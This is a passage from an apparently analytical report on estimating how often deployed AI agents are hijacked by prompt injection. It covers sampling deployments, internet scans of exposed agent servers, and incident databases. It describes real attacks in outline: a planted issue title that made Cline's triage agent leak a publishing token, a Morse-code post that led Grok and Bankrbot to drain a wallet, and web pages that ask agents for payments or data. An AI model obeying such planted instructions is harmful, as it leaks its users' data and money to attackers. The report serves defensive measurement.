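Analysts should weight pranks and serious attacks separately, because a joke on a personal website may get almost no visits, while a thief has good reason to put a page where agents will find it. Using the same weight for both could give a roughly correct estimate of total encounters but make serious attacks look much rarer than they are.

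### Access conditions for harm

As Stein points out, an agent can act on planted instructions only if it has suitable tools, for example to send email or transfer cryptocurrency. An attacker can steal private data only if the same agent has access to the data, reads untrusted content that carries the instruction, and has a way to send something out. An agent that can open any web address may be able to send data out by putting it in the address. Other harms have fewer requirements. An agent that can delete files can cause a loss without sending anything out, and a planted instruction can make a summary misleading even if the agent has no other abilities.

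Separate statistics on each condition don't show how many agents meet all three. Suppose 50% of agents can read private data, 60% read untrusted content and 40% can send information out. If these were independent, 12% of agents would meet all three conditions, but the true share could be anywhere from 0% to 40%. The conditions probably tend to occur in the same agents. In Stein's data, 94% of downloads of general-purpose servers, such as those that control a browser, involved tools that can act. A single browser tool can therefore both read untrusted content and send information out, and if the user is logged in to an email account, it may also be able to read private data.

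In the formula, an agent's permissions belong in the share of compromises that cause harm, not in exposure. Suppose two agents answer questions about a shop's products, and each reads 20,000 web pages a year and can send email. Agent A can open only the shop's public help files, while agent B can also open customers' orders and addresses. With 100,000 deployments of each agent and 1.45 injected pages per million, each group has 2,900 encounters a year. If every injection tells the agent to email all the files it can open to a stranger, and 2% succeed, each group has 58 compromises a year. If 1% of agent A's compromises and 50% of agent B's cause harm, there are about 0.6 harm events a year for agent A and 29 for agent B.

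An analyst who left agent A out of the exposure count because it has little to steal would miss half the encounters and half the compromises. Lowering A's exposure as well as its $h$ would count its limited permissions twice. Keeping exposure and $h$ separate also makes the estimate easier to update. If the shop later gives agent A access to customers' orders, its $h$ rises but its exposure stays the same.

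Some permissions affect the success rate rather than exposure. If agent A couldn't send email or anything else, it couldn't carry out the instruction, so the encounter would not be a compromise and $s$ would fall. Permission to read a new source, such as an inbox, can increase exposure, but the count of emails the agent reads already includes this effect.

Khodayari and colleagues found that injections that try to extract data or run commands are rare and mainly target customer support agents. They point out that these agents may have access to customer data and transaction systems, so a single compromise could do serious damage.

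Anthropic estimates that 80% of tool calls come from agents with at least one safeguard, that 73% have a person involved in some way, and that 0.8% of actions are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. These figures bear on $s$ and $h$, but the 73% is probably too high, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. The 0.8% is a share of actions, so it doesn't measure how many agents can do something irreversible. If every agent sent one such email in every 125 calls, the share would be 0.8%, even though all of them could act irreversibly. What an agent is able to do matters more than what it usually does, because a hijacked agent takes the action the attacker wants.

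Agents with more exposure may also have weaker safeguards. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without approving each action themselves in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. If the most active users also have the weakest approval checks, multiplying average exposure by an average success rate would underestimate the number of compromises. Experienced users interrupt Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which might prevent some attacks, though a hijacked agent can send an email before anyone has time to interrupt it.

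## Sampling deployments

Researchers have to examine individual deployments to find out how often heavy exposure and weak safeguards occur together. They can examine only some deployments, so they need a sampling frame, which is a list or procedure for choosing which ones to study.

### Why no complete list exists

Nobody has to register an agent. A company can build one on a rented model, an employee can install one without telling the IT department, and a hobbyist can run one on a spare laptop. Some agents exist for a few minutes on a temporary virtual machine. Every available frame therefore leaves out part of the population:

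| Frame | Who is left out | Likely effect on the estimated share of vulnerable deployments |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's own logs | Users of other products, and agents on models the developer doesn't host | Too low, if large developers have better safeguards |
| Internet scans | Agents on private machines or behind a VPN | Too high for weak logins, unclear for prompt injection |
| Public code repositories | Private code | Probably too high, because many projects are prototypes |
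| Product directories | Internal, specialised and little-known agents | Too low, if obscure agents are weaker |
| Security firms' customers | Individuals and most small businesses | Probably too low |
| Surveys of organisations | Individuals, and agents that staff installed without approval | Probably too low |

A developer's logs come closest to a complete list of deployments, but only for that developer's own products. If other companies build agents on its model, the developer can see their calls to the model but may know nothing about the filters and approval steps in their software.

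Repositories and registries list software, not deployments. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) collected 17,630 entries from six marketplaces and found only 8,401 valid projects. Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* estimates that 3.1% to 8.6% of more than 19,000 repositories for Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers contain exploitable flaws. This estimate covers repositories whether or not anyone uses their servers. Listings also change. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) examined the 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026 and found that 370 had moved to a different host under the same name.

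*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a directory of agent products, started with 95 candidates and kept 30. Each had to be publicly available, general-purpose and usable without programming, and to have either a prominent developer or a lot of public interest. These rules exclude agents that companies use only internally, as well as tools that can only write code. The index documents what developers have published about each product, but doesn't test the products or count their deployments.

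The index also cites a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies in mid-2025, in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. Those organisations could be running one trial or thousands of agents, and respondents may not know what their colleagues have installed. Companies can search their computers for agents, but this misses some too. The detector in *Detecting Shadow AI* reads configuration files in a user's profile, so it misses MCP servers set up inside a project folder.

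### Agents reachable from the internet

Internet scans produce the largest counts. A scanner contacts many addresses and identifies the software at each one from its response.

Several scans have looked for MCP servers, which supply tools to agents. Knostic, a security company, found 1,862 in 2025. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026) started with 28,715 candidates and confirmed 7,973 live servers. *MCP Servers on the Internet*, by the internet scanning company Censys, reports 12,520 services on 28 April 2026 and more than 21,000 on 6 May. Censys had started collecting this data only on 24 April, so much of the increase probably came from its scanner finding servers that were already online. In July, *Exposed by Design* combined eleven sources and confirmed 640 servers.

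Other scans have counted copies of OpenClaw, a personal agent that people run on their own machines or rented servers. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports 21,639 exposed instances on 31 January 2026. Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, counted more than 30,000 between 27 January and 8 February. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reports over 40,000 in the first 24 hours of scanning. *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) cites a SecurityScorecard peak of 135,000 in February and reports 63,070 in Censys data on 31 March. *ASTELD* (2026) cites reports of more than 500,000 in late March, about eight times the 31 March count.

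Some of these differences reflect real growth and decline, and some come from how each scanner recognises the software. Counts also depend on whether they cover one day or a longer period. Cruz's total includes every instance seen on any of 13 days, even if its owner had since shut it down. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) found 152,137 addresses with exposed Ollama servers (which run models, not agents) over a year, and far fewer may have been online on any given day. Servers can disappear quickly. Of the 464 MCP servers that *Exposed by Design* confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) were gone three days later.

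Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both. *Exposed by Design* confirmed 464 servers in an earlier July scan and 296 on 24 July, with 271 appearing in both. If the scans were random samples of a fixed population, its size would be about 464 × 296 / 271, or 507. This is too low, since the study confirmed 640 different servers over four scans and Censys had already found more than 21,000. The two July scans used the same sources, so they tended to find the same servers. Comparing lists from unrelated sources, such as an internet scan and a developer's logs, would work better.

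### Reachable, vulnerable and attacked

An agent that anyone can reach may still require a login. Censys found that most of the OpenClaw instances it could reach required a token, which works like a password. Some of these tokens may be easy to guess, because OpenClaw accepted a token as short as the letter "a", according to Cruz.

How a study finds servers can also affect how insecure they appear. All 119 servers that Knostic checked by hand listed their tools without a login, but Zhou and colleagues found that only 40.55% of theirs did. *Exposed by Design* tested only servers that did not require a login, so its sample left out many of the better-protected ones. It found that 91.8% of its 414 servers lacked OAuth, a standard login system, compared with about 70% in Zhou and colleagues' data.

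A server without a login may also have nothing worth stealing. Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of such servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations, but one gave access to more than 5,000 internal business records, including customers' names and addresses.

SecurityScorecard flagged 35.4% of exposed OpenClaw instances as vulnerable to remote code execution, in which an attacker runs commands on the machine. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that the company linked 549 of 40,214 instances, or 1.4%, to earlier breach activity. Even the 1.4% doesn't measure how many agents were hijacked, because that activity could have involved other software at the same address.

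Attackers look for these servers. Cruz quotes the operators of a decoy, who saw the first probes within minutes and found that the more sophisticated attackers ignored the AI and targeted the software around it. On 31 March, CyberDesserts found 9,993 addresses scanning OpenClaw's usual port, 3,282 of which a monitoring company had classified as malicious. Other software also uses that port, so some of the scans may have been aimed at something else, and a scan doesn't show that a server was compromised.

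A scan for open ports may miss most of the agents exposed to indirect prompt injection, such as email assistants with no open port. Closing an OpenClaw agent's port stops people from connecting to it directly, but the agent can still receive instructions in the emails it reads.

### A review of 100 agents

The most quoted percentages about agent security in 2026 come from a review of products. *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026) scored 100 agents in ten classes and concluded that only 11% are both capable and well defended. The reviewers did not give the agents hostile documents, and Adversa AI's web page for the project, also titled *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, states that the review is "not a penetration test or hands-on security audit". Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) nevertheless says in its headline that only 11%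 "survive a single hostile document".

According to Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction*, reviewers used public evidence about each agent's default settings to score its attack surface from 1 to 10 and its defences from 0 to 15. The 11% are agents that scored at least 5 for attack surface and at least 7 for defences. Another 33% scored at least 7 for defences but below 5 for attack surface. So 44% of the agents were well defended by the review's own standard.

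A published flaw raises an agent's attack surface score, and a serious flaw in how the agent runs tools can add 0.6 points. An increase of that size would move even a well-defended agent from 4.8 to 5.4 and into the 11%.

Low defence scores may partly reflect secrecy rather than weak defences. An agent gets no credit for a control if there is no evidence that it exists, and at most two points out of three if the only evidence is the vendor's documentation.

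Neelou and colleagues chose the agents for "class coverage and market relevance, not exhaustiveness". If they had drawn 100 products at random, the 95% confidence interval around 11% would run from about 6% to 19%, but that interval doesn't apply to a sample chosen this way. Each product also counts once, whether it has a thousand users or a hundred million. If the 11 products were the most popular ones, they could account for most deployments.

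Customers also change the default settings. Neelou and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend scoring every agent twice, once as shipped and once as the customer configured it. The published percentages therefore describe only the default versions of these 100 products, as far as public evidence showed in mid-2026, and not any wider population of products or deployments.

The review also reports that 98% of the agents can access private data, are exposed to untrusted content and can use tools, and infers that one hostile document can compromise almost any agent in production. A successful attack on an agent with these three properties could do damage, but such an agent can still ignore nearly every planted instruction.

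### Designing a better sample

A better study would start by defining its population, for example all deployments that completed at least one task in October and can read text written by outsiders. The task requirement excludes abandoned installations. The researchers would also need to decide whether an agent that one person runs on two computers counts once or twice.

Researchers could draw accounts at random from the logs of developers willing to cooperate. To reach other agents, they could pick organisations and households at random and ask to search their computers. An agent that could be sampled both ways is more likely to be selected, so it should get a lower weight.

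Stratifying means dividing the population into groups and sampling each one separately. The most useful groups here are probably agent types and permissions, since these affect both how attackers can reach an agent and what it can do. If $W_h$ is group $h$'s share of all deployments and $p_h$ is the share of that group's sample that proves vulnerable, the estimated prevalence is

$$p = \sum_h W_h \times p_h$$

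Suppose researchers test 500 deployments in each of three groups, with invented results:

| Permissions | Share of deployments | Vulnerable in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Read and answer only | 80% | 2 of 500 (0.4%) |
| Edit files and run code | 15% | 10 of 500 (2%) |
| Send messages or make payments | 5% | 40 of 500 (8%) |

The weighted estimate is 1.02%. Dividing the 52 vulnerable deployments by 1,500 gives 3.5%, which is too high because the riskiest group makes up a third of the sample but only a twentieth of the population.

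In this example, stratifying makes the overall estimate hardly any more precise than a simple random sample of 1,500 would. Stratifying is still useful because a simple random sample would include only about 75 agents that can send messages or make payments, too few to learn much about the group where a compromise could do the most damage.

The weights must be estimated, and the estimates can be wrong. If 10% of deployments could send messages or make payments and 75% could only read and answer, the same test results would give 1.4%. Registries and surveys may be more useful for estimating these shares than for measuring vulnerability.

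Refusals can cause a larger error. Suppose 30% of the operators agree to a test and 1% of their agents are vulnerable. If 3% of the other operators' agents are vulnerable, the true prevalence is 2.4%, but the test would estimate 1%. A larger sample wouldn't fix this. Researchers could get some idea of how refusers differ by comparing the settings of operators who agreed immediately with those of operators who agreed only after several requests.

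### Sample size and shared models

To estimate a prevalence $p$ to within a margin $e$ with 95% confidence, a simple random sample needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times p(1-p)}{e^2}$$

deployments. For a prevalence of 1% and a margin of half a percentage point, this is about 1,520. Such a sample would contain only about 15 vulnerable deployments, so the formula is approximate. A method better suited to small counts gives an interval of about 0.6% to 1.6%.

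The calculation assumes the deployments are independent, but many share software and settings. Censys found that 42.6% of MCP services had exactly the same set of tools as at least one other service, and 319 services belonged to a single family. If one agent follows a planted instruction, others with the same configuration are more likely to follow it too.

The design effect is the factor by which this clustering increases the required sample. It equals $1 + (m-1)\rho$, the denominator in the earlier formula for effective sample size. With 20 sampled deployments per configuration ($m$) and a correlation ($\rho$) of 0.1, the design effect is 2.9, which raises the required sample from 1,520 deployments to about 4,400. Both values are assumptions, and a pilot study should measure the correlation before the sample size is final.

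Shared models are a harder problem because there are few of them. Nearly all the products in the AI Agent Index rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. With $k$ equally large clusters, the effective sample size cannot exceed $k/\rho$, however many deployments researchers test. Three model families and a correlation of 0.01 would limit it to 300, far below 1,520.

Making each model family a stratum solves this problem. If the study covers all the families in use and weights them correctly, differences between them don't add to the sampling error. The limit of 300 applies again if someone uses the results to predict how vulnerable agents on next year's models will be, because the study then samples only three of the model families that people might use.

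### Testing live deployments

Once operators have agreed, researchers could test the operators' agents with marker instructions, which ask for a harmless action that the researchers can detect. For example, they could email each agent an instruction to visit a web address created only for testing that deployment, so a visit would identify the agent.

Some agents might open the address for other reasons, such as checking whether the link is safe. A comparison group should receive the same email with the address but no instruction. If 5% of agents in the test group and 3% in the comparison group visit the address, the instruction raised the visit rate by about two percentage points. Researchers also need to record whether each agent read the email.

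An agent's response to a harmless request may not predict its response to a harmful one. A model might open a web page but refuse to send out a password, and some safeguards activate only when an agent tries to transmit private data. For a more realistic test, researchers could place a fake password in the account and ask the agent to send it to them. This carries little risk if the password opens nothing and the researchers control the destination.

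One attempt per deployment isn't enough to measure what share of deployments are vulnerable. If 1% of agents obey, 1% could always obey, or every agent could obey 1% of the time. Repeating the test on the agents that obeyed would help tell these cases apart, since nearly all of them would obey again in the first case and hardly any in the second. Researchers should also publish the set of instructions and the number of attempts along with the percentage.

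A bug bounty on a live product pays outsiders who find ways to attack it. This can reveal attacks that the researchers didn't think of, including ones that depend on how the product works outside a laboratory. But participants usually report only their successes and choose their own targets, so a bounty can't show what share of attempts succeed or what share of deployments are vulnerable. Here, it would mainly supply new techniques for the marker tests.

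Consent limits how realistic these tests can be. Operators who know about a test may tighten their settings or watch their agents more closely, which would make the agents look more secure than they usually are. To reduce this effect, testers can record the settings before asking for permission, then run the test at an unannounced time within an agreed month. The developer may also need to agree, since its terms of use could forbid attacks on its service.

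An operator also can't consent for everyone whose data the agent handles. A mailbox contains messages from people who know nothing about the study, and complete logs would expose those messages to the researchers. The researchers could instead have software on the operator's side report only whether the agent read the marker and what it did next.

*Exposed by Design* sent test inputs to servers on the public internet without relying on their operators' consent. One of these inputs checked for a database flaw. The study limited the number of connections, kept only the data it needed to document each flaw, and gave server maintainers 90 days' notice before publishing. Censys was more cautious and only read the servers' descriptions of their tools. Many countries have laws against unauthorised access to computers, and the absence of a password may not count as permission. For example, the customer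 database that Zhou and colleagues found had no password, but its operator had meant it to be internal.

A marker test measures how many deployments are vulnerable, not how many have been attacked. With an operator's permission, researchers could also look for real attacks by searching the emails and web pages the agent has read for instructions that strangers planted, then checking the tool logs to see whether the agent followed them.

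## Reported incidents as an independent check

Until researchers have searched many more deployments for real attacks, publicly reported incidents are one of the few checks on an estimate built from attack density, exposure and success rates. They come from victims, researchers and journalists, and don't depend on any of those three numbers. But they cover only compromises that somebody noticed and made public.

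### Comparing an estimate with the reports

If $C$ compromises occur in a year and the ascertainment is $a$, the expected number of reported compromises is

$$R = C \times a$$

In an earlier example with invented numbers, a million agents suffered 9,000 compromises a year. If 1% of compromises are reported, there should be about 90 reports. Suppose a thorough search finds only 3. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Either the estimate of compromises is about 30 times too high, or the share reported is closer to 0.03%, or both numbers are somewhat wrong.

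The same calculation can be reversed to estimate compromises from reports. Four reports and an ascertainment of 1% imply about 400 compromises. But small counts vary a lot by chance, and the 95% confidence interval around a count of four runs from 1.1 to 10.2. Even if the 1% is exactly right, the corresponding interval for compromises runs from about 110 to 1,020.

Even with no reports, there could have been hundreds of compromises. If $C$ is the number of compromises and $a$ is the ascertainment, the probability of seeing no reports is $\exp(-C \times a)$, which falls to 5% when $C \times a$ is about 3. With an ascertainment of 1%, a year without reports gives an upper limit of about 300 compromises. The limit would be about 30 if ascertainment were 10%, and about 3,000 if it were 0.1%.

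This check is informative only if the analyst has an independent basis for $a$. Otherwise, the analyst can always choose a value that makes the reports agree with the estimate. Ascertainment can be broken into four steps: the victim notices that something went wrong, traces it to a hijacked agent, and reports it, and then somebody adds the report to a public list. If the shares that pass each step are 20%, 50%, 20% and 50%, ascertainment is 1%. These shares are invented, but an analyst could look for evidence on each one separately.

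The reports and the estimate must also use the same unit. *The Agent Incident Registry* records a malware campaign once, however many victims it has, so the poisoned add-on in the earlier example would add one record to the registry but thousands of compromises to the estimate.

### What the public record contains

Most public records of agent incidents don't describe a hijacked agent. *The Agent Incident Registry* sorts its 487 records by how each event came to light:

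| How the event came to light | Records | Records with realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure of a flaw | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Not all of the 92 harmful attacks in the first row are compromises of agents. A generative AI system took the action in only 56 of the 110 records from the wild, and 44 of those involved realised harm. Even those 44 can include cases where someone deliberately used an agent to attack others.

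Research demonstrations are easy to find but rarely have victims. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four from about ten days in July. In one, the company Manifold Security showed that a browser extension could fake a user's click and make Claude for Chrome read the user's email.

EchoLeak, the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw described earlier, has no known victims, though this doesn't prove that nobody used it before Microsoft learned of it.

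Attempts in the wild include most of the injections on public web pages and the detections in vendors' logs. In the cryptocurrency payment scam that Zscaler found, the attacker's wallet had received payments, but all were larger than the amount the page requested. Four of the 26 models Zscaler tested made the payment, but only in Zscaler's own sandbox, with no real money. The case is good evidence that someone attempted theft, but not that anyone lost money to the scam.

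A case from December 2026 is harder to classify. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), Alibaba Cloud said it would stop sending AI agents prompts that asked for local data and the agents' operating instructions. The company had used the prompts to combat abuse. A cloud provider can set rules for its own service but has no authority over files on a user's computer, so the prompts were attacks under the definitions used here, and any agent that handed over such files was compromised. Counting those agents would require their logs.

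### Compromises by outside attackers

The best-documented case involves Cline, a company that makes an open-source coding agent. On 21 December 2025, Cline began using an AI agent to sort the bug reports and requests posted to its code repository. Anyone with a GitHub account could post one, and the agent could run commands. *Clinejection*, by the security researcher Adnan Khan, explains how an attacker could plant an instruction in the title of a report and, starting from this agent, obtain the credentials that Cline used to publish its software.

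Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026 and got no useful reply to that or several later messages. He published it on 9 February, and Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes. But according to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), the company deleted the wrong token when it replaced its credentials. On 17 February, an unknown party used the still-active token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate program, on the user's machine. Cline found no other changes. The version was available for about eight hours, and The Hacker News (2026) reports roughly 4,000 downloads. The victims were Cline and the people who installed that version.

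Even in this case, part of the account is inferred. Khan saw signs of an intrusion in Cline's build records from 31 January to 3 February, but wrote that it was unclear whether the intruder had got in through the agent. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* adds that the attacker's account opened and closed several test reports on 31 January. A hijacked agent is by far the most likely explanation, but there is better evidence for the stolen token than for the instruction that led to it.

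The second case is a theft on 4 May 2026 from a cryptocurrency wallet linked to Grok, the AI model made by xAI. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts the loss at 3 billion tokens, worth $150,000 to $200,000. The attacker posted a message in Morse code on X. Grok reportedly translated it in a public reply that tagged Bankrbot, an automated trading agent, and Bankrbot made the transfer. CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* notes that the original message had been deleted before its reporters could review it, so the account of the message is secondhand.

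The registry also contains a 2026 research demonstration in which attacker-controlled code ran on the machines of 16 users who had not consented. Although the attackers were researchers, the users' agents were still compromised. The malicious OpenClaw skills that Check Point described probably compromised many more agents than the other three cases combined, but that case is the least useful for checking an estimate because it has a download count but no list of victims.

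### Incident databases and official schemes

The AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor and AIAAIC are public collections of incidents involving any kind of AI. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) counted 905 entries in AIAAIC and 657 in the AI Incident Database in May 2024. Anyone can submit an incident to either, and editors review submissions before publishing them. Most entries don't involve hijacked agents. One AIAAIC entry, for example, is a complaint about the data Adobe used to train an image generator.

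An entry in the AI Incident Database collects published accounts of an event rather than results from a new investigation. *Incident 1680*, on the Cline case, links to five reports: Khan's post, the official security advisory, Cline's post-mortem and two posts by security companies. It lists the alleged victims but doesn't give the number of compromised agents. The database groups an incident with an earlier one if the causes, harms and AI system are the same, so a hundred similar hijackings could appear as one incident.

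The OECD's monitor gathers news articles automatically, with a processing window of four days. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out that articles about one event can appear months apart, so the monitor may split the event into several entries. It may also create an entry for an article about a trend. The number of entries can be higher or lower than the number of incidents.

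Official schemes cover only the events they were set up to collect. *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Spain's data protection agency disclosed the country's first personal data breach carried out with an AI agent. The agent worked for the attacker, so this was not a compromise in the sense used here. The summary of the software advisory *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (OSV, 2026) describes the Cline incident as an unauthorised publication with a modified installation script, so a search of summaries for "prompt injection" would miss it.

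Organizations that collect incident reports in older fields warn about the limits of their data. According to the registry, the operators of a public database of data breaches warn that disclosure laws skew what it contains. NASA states that the reports in its voluntary aviation safety system cannot be used to estimate how often incidents occur.

### "Few are reported, so few occur"

This argument needs all four steps in ascertainment to work reasonably well.

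Victims can report only the attacks they notice. Real attackers have good reason to hide their attacks from the user, as contestants in the Gray Swan competition generally had to. In the payment scam that Zscaler found, the attackers asked for only a few dollars. Zscaler's Amit Banker told SC Media that they may have chosen a small amount to avoid fraud alerts and suspicion. If so, the most common thefts could be the ones that victims are least likely to notice.

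Companies can miss an intrusion even when they are looking for one. On 11 February, Cline told Khan that it had audited every release since December and found no unauthorised ones. This was probably true, but the attacker already had a working token and didn't use it to publish anything until 17 February. Someone who counted incidents on 16 February would have found a flaw and some suspicious build failures, but no confirmed victim.

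Victims who notice the damage must also find its cause, which is difficult without a record of what the agent read. Researchers could reconstruct the Cline attack partly because a public archive keeps a history of activity on GitHub. A private inbox has no such archive, and an attacker's email may be gone by the time anyone investigates. Many published accounts are also incomplete. For 390 of the registry's 487 records, the sources contain no information on whether any safeguard worked or failed.

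Next, someone has to report the incident. A company that privately pays a researcher for finding a flaw may fix it without telling the public. This hides a compromise only if an attacker had already used the flaw, because a researcher who attacks a test account has not compromised a victim. For example, if Cline had quietly fixed its flaw in early February, the public might never have learned that an intruder had already used it.

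Which incidents get reported also depends on who chooses to publish. Of the 336 registry records in which a generative AI system acted, 75 came from a single security researcher's website. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 AI incidents with companies' filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, warns that databases rely on media coverage and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. When a filing doesn't mention the type of risk behind an incident, the study can't determine whether the incident cost the company nothing or the company did not disclose the cost.

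The last step is recording. Errors here can raise or lower the incident count, and they matter a lot because there are so few confirmed cases. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) labels Zscaler's findings an incident with realised harm and refers to financial losses, but an AI system wrote that label and Zscaler documented no such losses. The registry also has a record of an exposed token that someone used to publish an unauthorised package, which appears to be the Cline case. It is one of the two harmful events under responsible disclosure, so an analyst who counted only attacks in the wild would leave it out.

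### Where a lack of reports is informative

The argument is much stronger for large thefts and mass attacks than for compromises in general, where it fails. Someone who loses $150,000 usually notices, and anyone can see transfers on a public blockchain. The theft from the Grok-linked wallet quickly reached the press and at least two incident databases.

Mass attacks also leave traces that outsiders can see. The altered version of Cline's tool appeared at 11:26 UTC on 17 February, and the security company StepSecurity's automated monitor flagged it at 11:40. One warning sign was that a person's account had published it, whereas Cline normally used an automated system. Microsoft noticed a small increase in OpenClaw installations the same day. However, this monitoring detected the bad release and did not detect the hijacked agent. If the intrusion began on 31 January, 17 days passed before anyone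 saw a definite consequence.

Developers have an even better view of their own products. If thousands of agents started sending files to the same address, a developer that monitored its traffic would probably notice. It would be less likely to notice a few hundred agents each following a different instruction, especially if the actions looked like ordinary work. Developers cannot see agents that other people run on their own computers with downloadable models.

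The share of compromises that become public differs so much between types that an analyst should apply the check to each type separately. Suppose there are 10 large thefts a year, half of which become public, and 10,000 minor compromises, of which one in 10,000 does. The public record would contain about six cases, five of them large thefts. An analyst who assumed that half of all compromises become public would estimate a total of 12 instead of 10,010. For large thefts alone, the same assumption would give the correct total of 10. If no large thefts were reported in a year, it would imply with 95% confidence that there were no more than about six.

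### Estimating the incidents that nobody listed

Capture-recapture, the method from ecology applied earlier to two scans of tool servers, can also use the overlap between lists of incidents to estimate what share of incidents get recorded. Epidemiologists have used it to estimate how many cases disease registries miss. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) cites applications to cancer and to tuberculosis in Portugal.

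Suppose one list has 40 confirmed incidents, another has 30, and six incidents appear on both. The second list contains six of the first list's 40 incidents, or 15%. If the lists are independent, the second list should also contain about 15% of all incidents. Its 30 incidents are then 15% of the total, which must be about 200. In general, for lists of $n_1$ and $n_2$ incidents that share $m$,

$$N = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m} = \frac{40 \times 30}{6} = 200$$

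This formula tends to give too high a total when the overlap is small. A standard correction gives

$$N = \frac{(n_1 + 1)(n_2 + 1)}{m + 1} - 1 = \frac{41 \times 31}{7} - 1 \approx 181$$

The two lists contain 64 different incidents. The corrected estimate of the total is about 181, which implies that about 117 incidents are on neither list and that the two lists together capture about 35% of the total. The estimate is imprecise because only six incidents appear on both lists, and an approximate 95% interval for the total runs from 80 to 281.

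A bigger problem is that incident lists are rarely independent. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both have entries for the Grok-linked theft, and both rely on published reports, so an incident that gets into the news is likely to be on both lists and one that doesn't is probably on neither. This makes the overlap larger than it would be by chance, and the estimated total too low.

Suppose that incidents on the first list are $k$ times as likely to appear on the second list as incidents in general. The expected overlap is then $k$ times as large, so the first formula gives $N/k$ instead of $N$. If there are 200 incidents and $k$ is 3, the lists will share about 18 incidents and the estimate will be 67. The lists would contain 52 different incidents, which is about three quarters of the estimate but only about a quarter of the true total.

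Other errors make the total too high. If one list specialises in cryptocurrency thefts and the other in attacks on software developers, they will share few incidents even if both are fairly complete. An analyst may also fail to notice that two descriptions refer to the same event. If 10 of the 40 incidents on the first list were research demonstrations that the second list had left out, removing them would reduce the first estimate from 200 to 150.

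The registry was compiled from 602 candidate records from 17 kinds of sources, and 115 duplicates were merged. According to the registry, the duplicates should not be used to estimate how many incidents remain undisclosed, because the sources overlap and are not random samples.

With three or more lists, analysts can estimate some of the dependence between them, for example by checking whether two lists share more incidents than either shares with the third. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses data on which of several reporting systems recorded each known deadly incident, and how many people died in it, to estimate total incidents and total deaths, including those that no system recorded. A similar study of agents could record how many deployments each incident affected.

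The most useful lists would come from people who learn about compromises in different ways, such as a developer that finds them in its logs and a bank that hears from customers about payments they didn't intend. The developer and the bank would be far less likely to copy cases from each other than two groups collecting news stories. To match their cases, they would need to share details such as the time and amount of each payment. Even then, the estimate would leave out compromises that had no chance of appearing on one of the lists, such as a misleading summary that cost the user no money.

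## A worked estimate and its uncertainty

Incident lists will rarely include misleading summaries that cost nobody money, so estimates of how often agents write them have to come from the formula. The public web is the best channel for a first estimate, because researchers have measured both how many pages carry injections and how often models follow them.

### A billion page fetches

If each agent reads 20,000 web pages a year, as in earlier examples, 50,000 agents make a billion fetches a year. Khodayari and colleagues supply the other three inputs, but each needs an assumption before it applies to agents.

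| Input | Value | What was measured | What is assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages fetched | 1 billion | Nothing | A round number, used as the unit |
| Pages with an injection | 8 per million | October 2025 crawl | Agents fetch the same kinds of pages as the crawler |
| Encounters in which the agent obeys | 0.6% to 8% | Models summarising 100 injected pages | Agents with tools respond the same way |
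| Injections that seek commands or data | 1.1% | 170 of 15,387, from three sources | The share is the same in the crawl, and agents obey these as often as the rest |

At 8 injected pages per million, the agents encounter injected pages about 8,000 times. If they follow the injected instructions 0.6% to 8% of the time, about 50 to 650 of these encounters end in compromise. About 1.1% of those compromises involve an instruction to run commands or hand over data, so roughly 0.5 to 7 are serious. A single agent would be compromised once every 77 to 1,000 years, and seriously compromised once every 7,000 to 100,000 years.

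These numbers illustrate the method and are not a forecast, because the models in the test only wrote summaries and the purposes come from a wider set of pages than the density. Models might also obey a demand for data more often, or much less often, than a demand for random numbers.

The range for obedience is also less certain than it looks. The 8% applies only to small models reading plain text. Other groups of models obeyed 2.4% to 3.4% of the time in that format. The 0.6% is an average over all formats for medium-sized and closed-source models. Closed-source models followed the injection in 5 of 800 runs. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval would be 0.2% to 1.5%, but the true interval is wider because the runs reused the same 100 pages.

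### Changing one input at a time

The comparisons below start from the assumption that agents obey 2% of the time, which is near the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale. At that rate, the 8,000 encounters produce 160 compromises, of which 1.8 are serious. Each row changes only one input. All the changes are assumptions, though some use a number from a related measurement.

| Change | Compromises | Serious compromises |
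|---|---|---|
| None | 160 | 1.8 |
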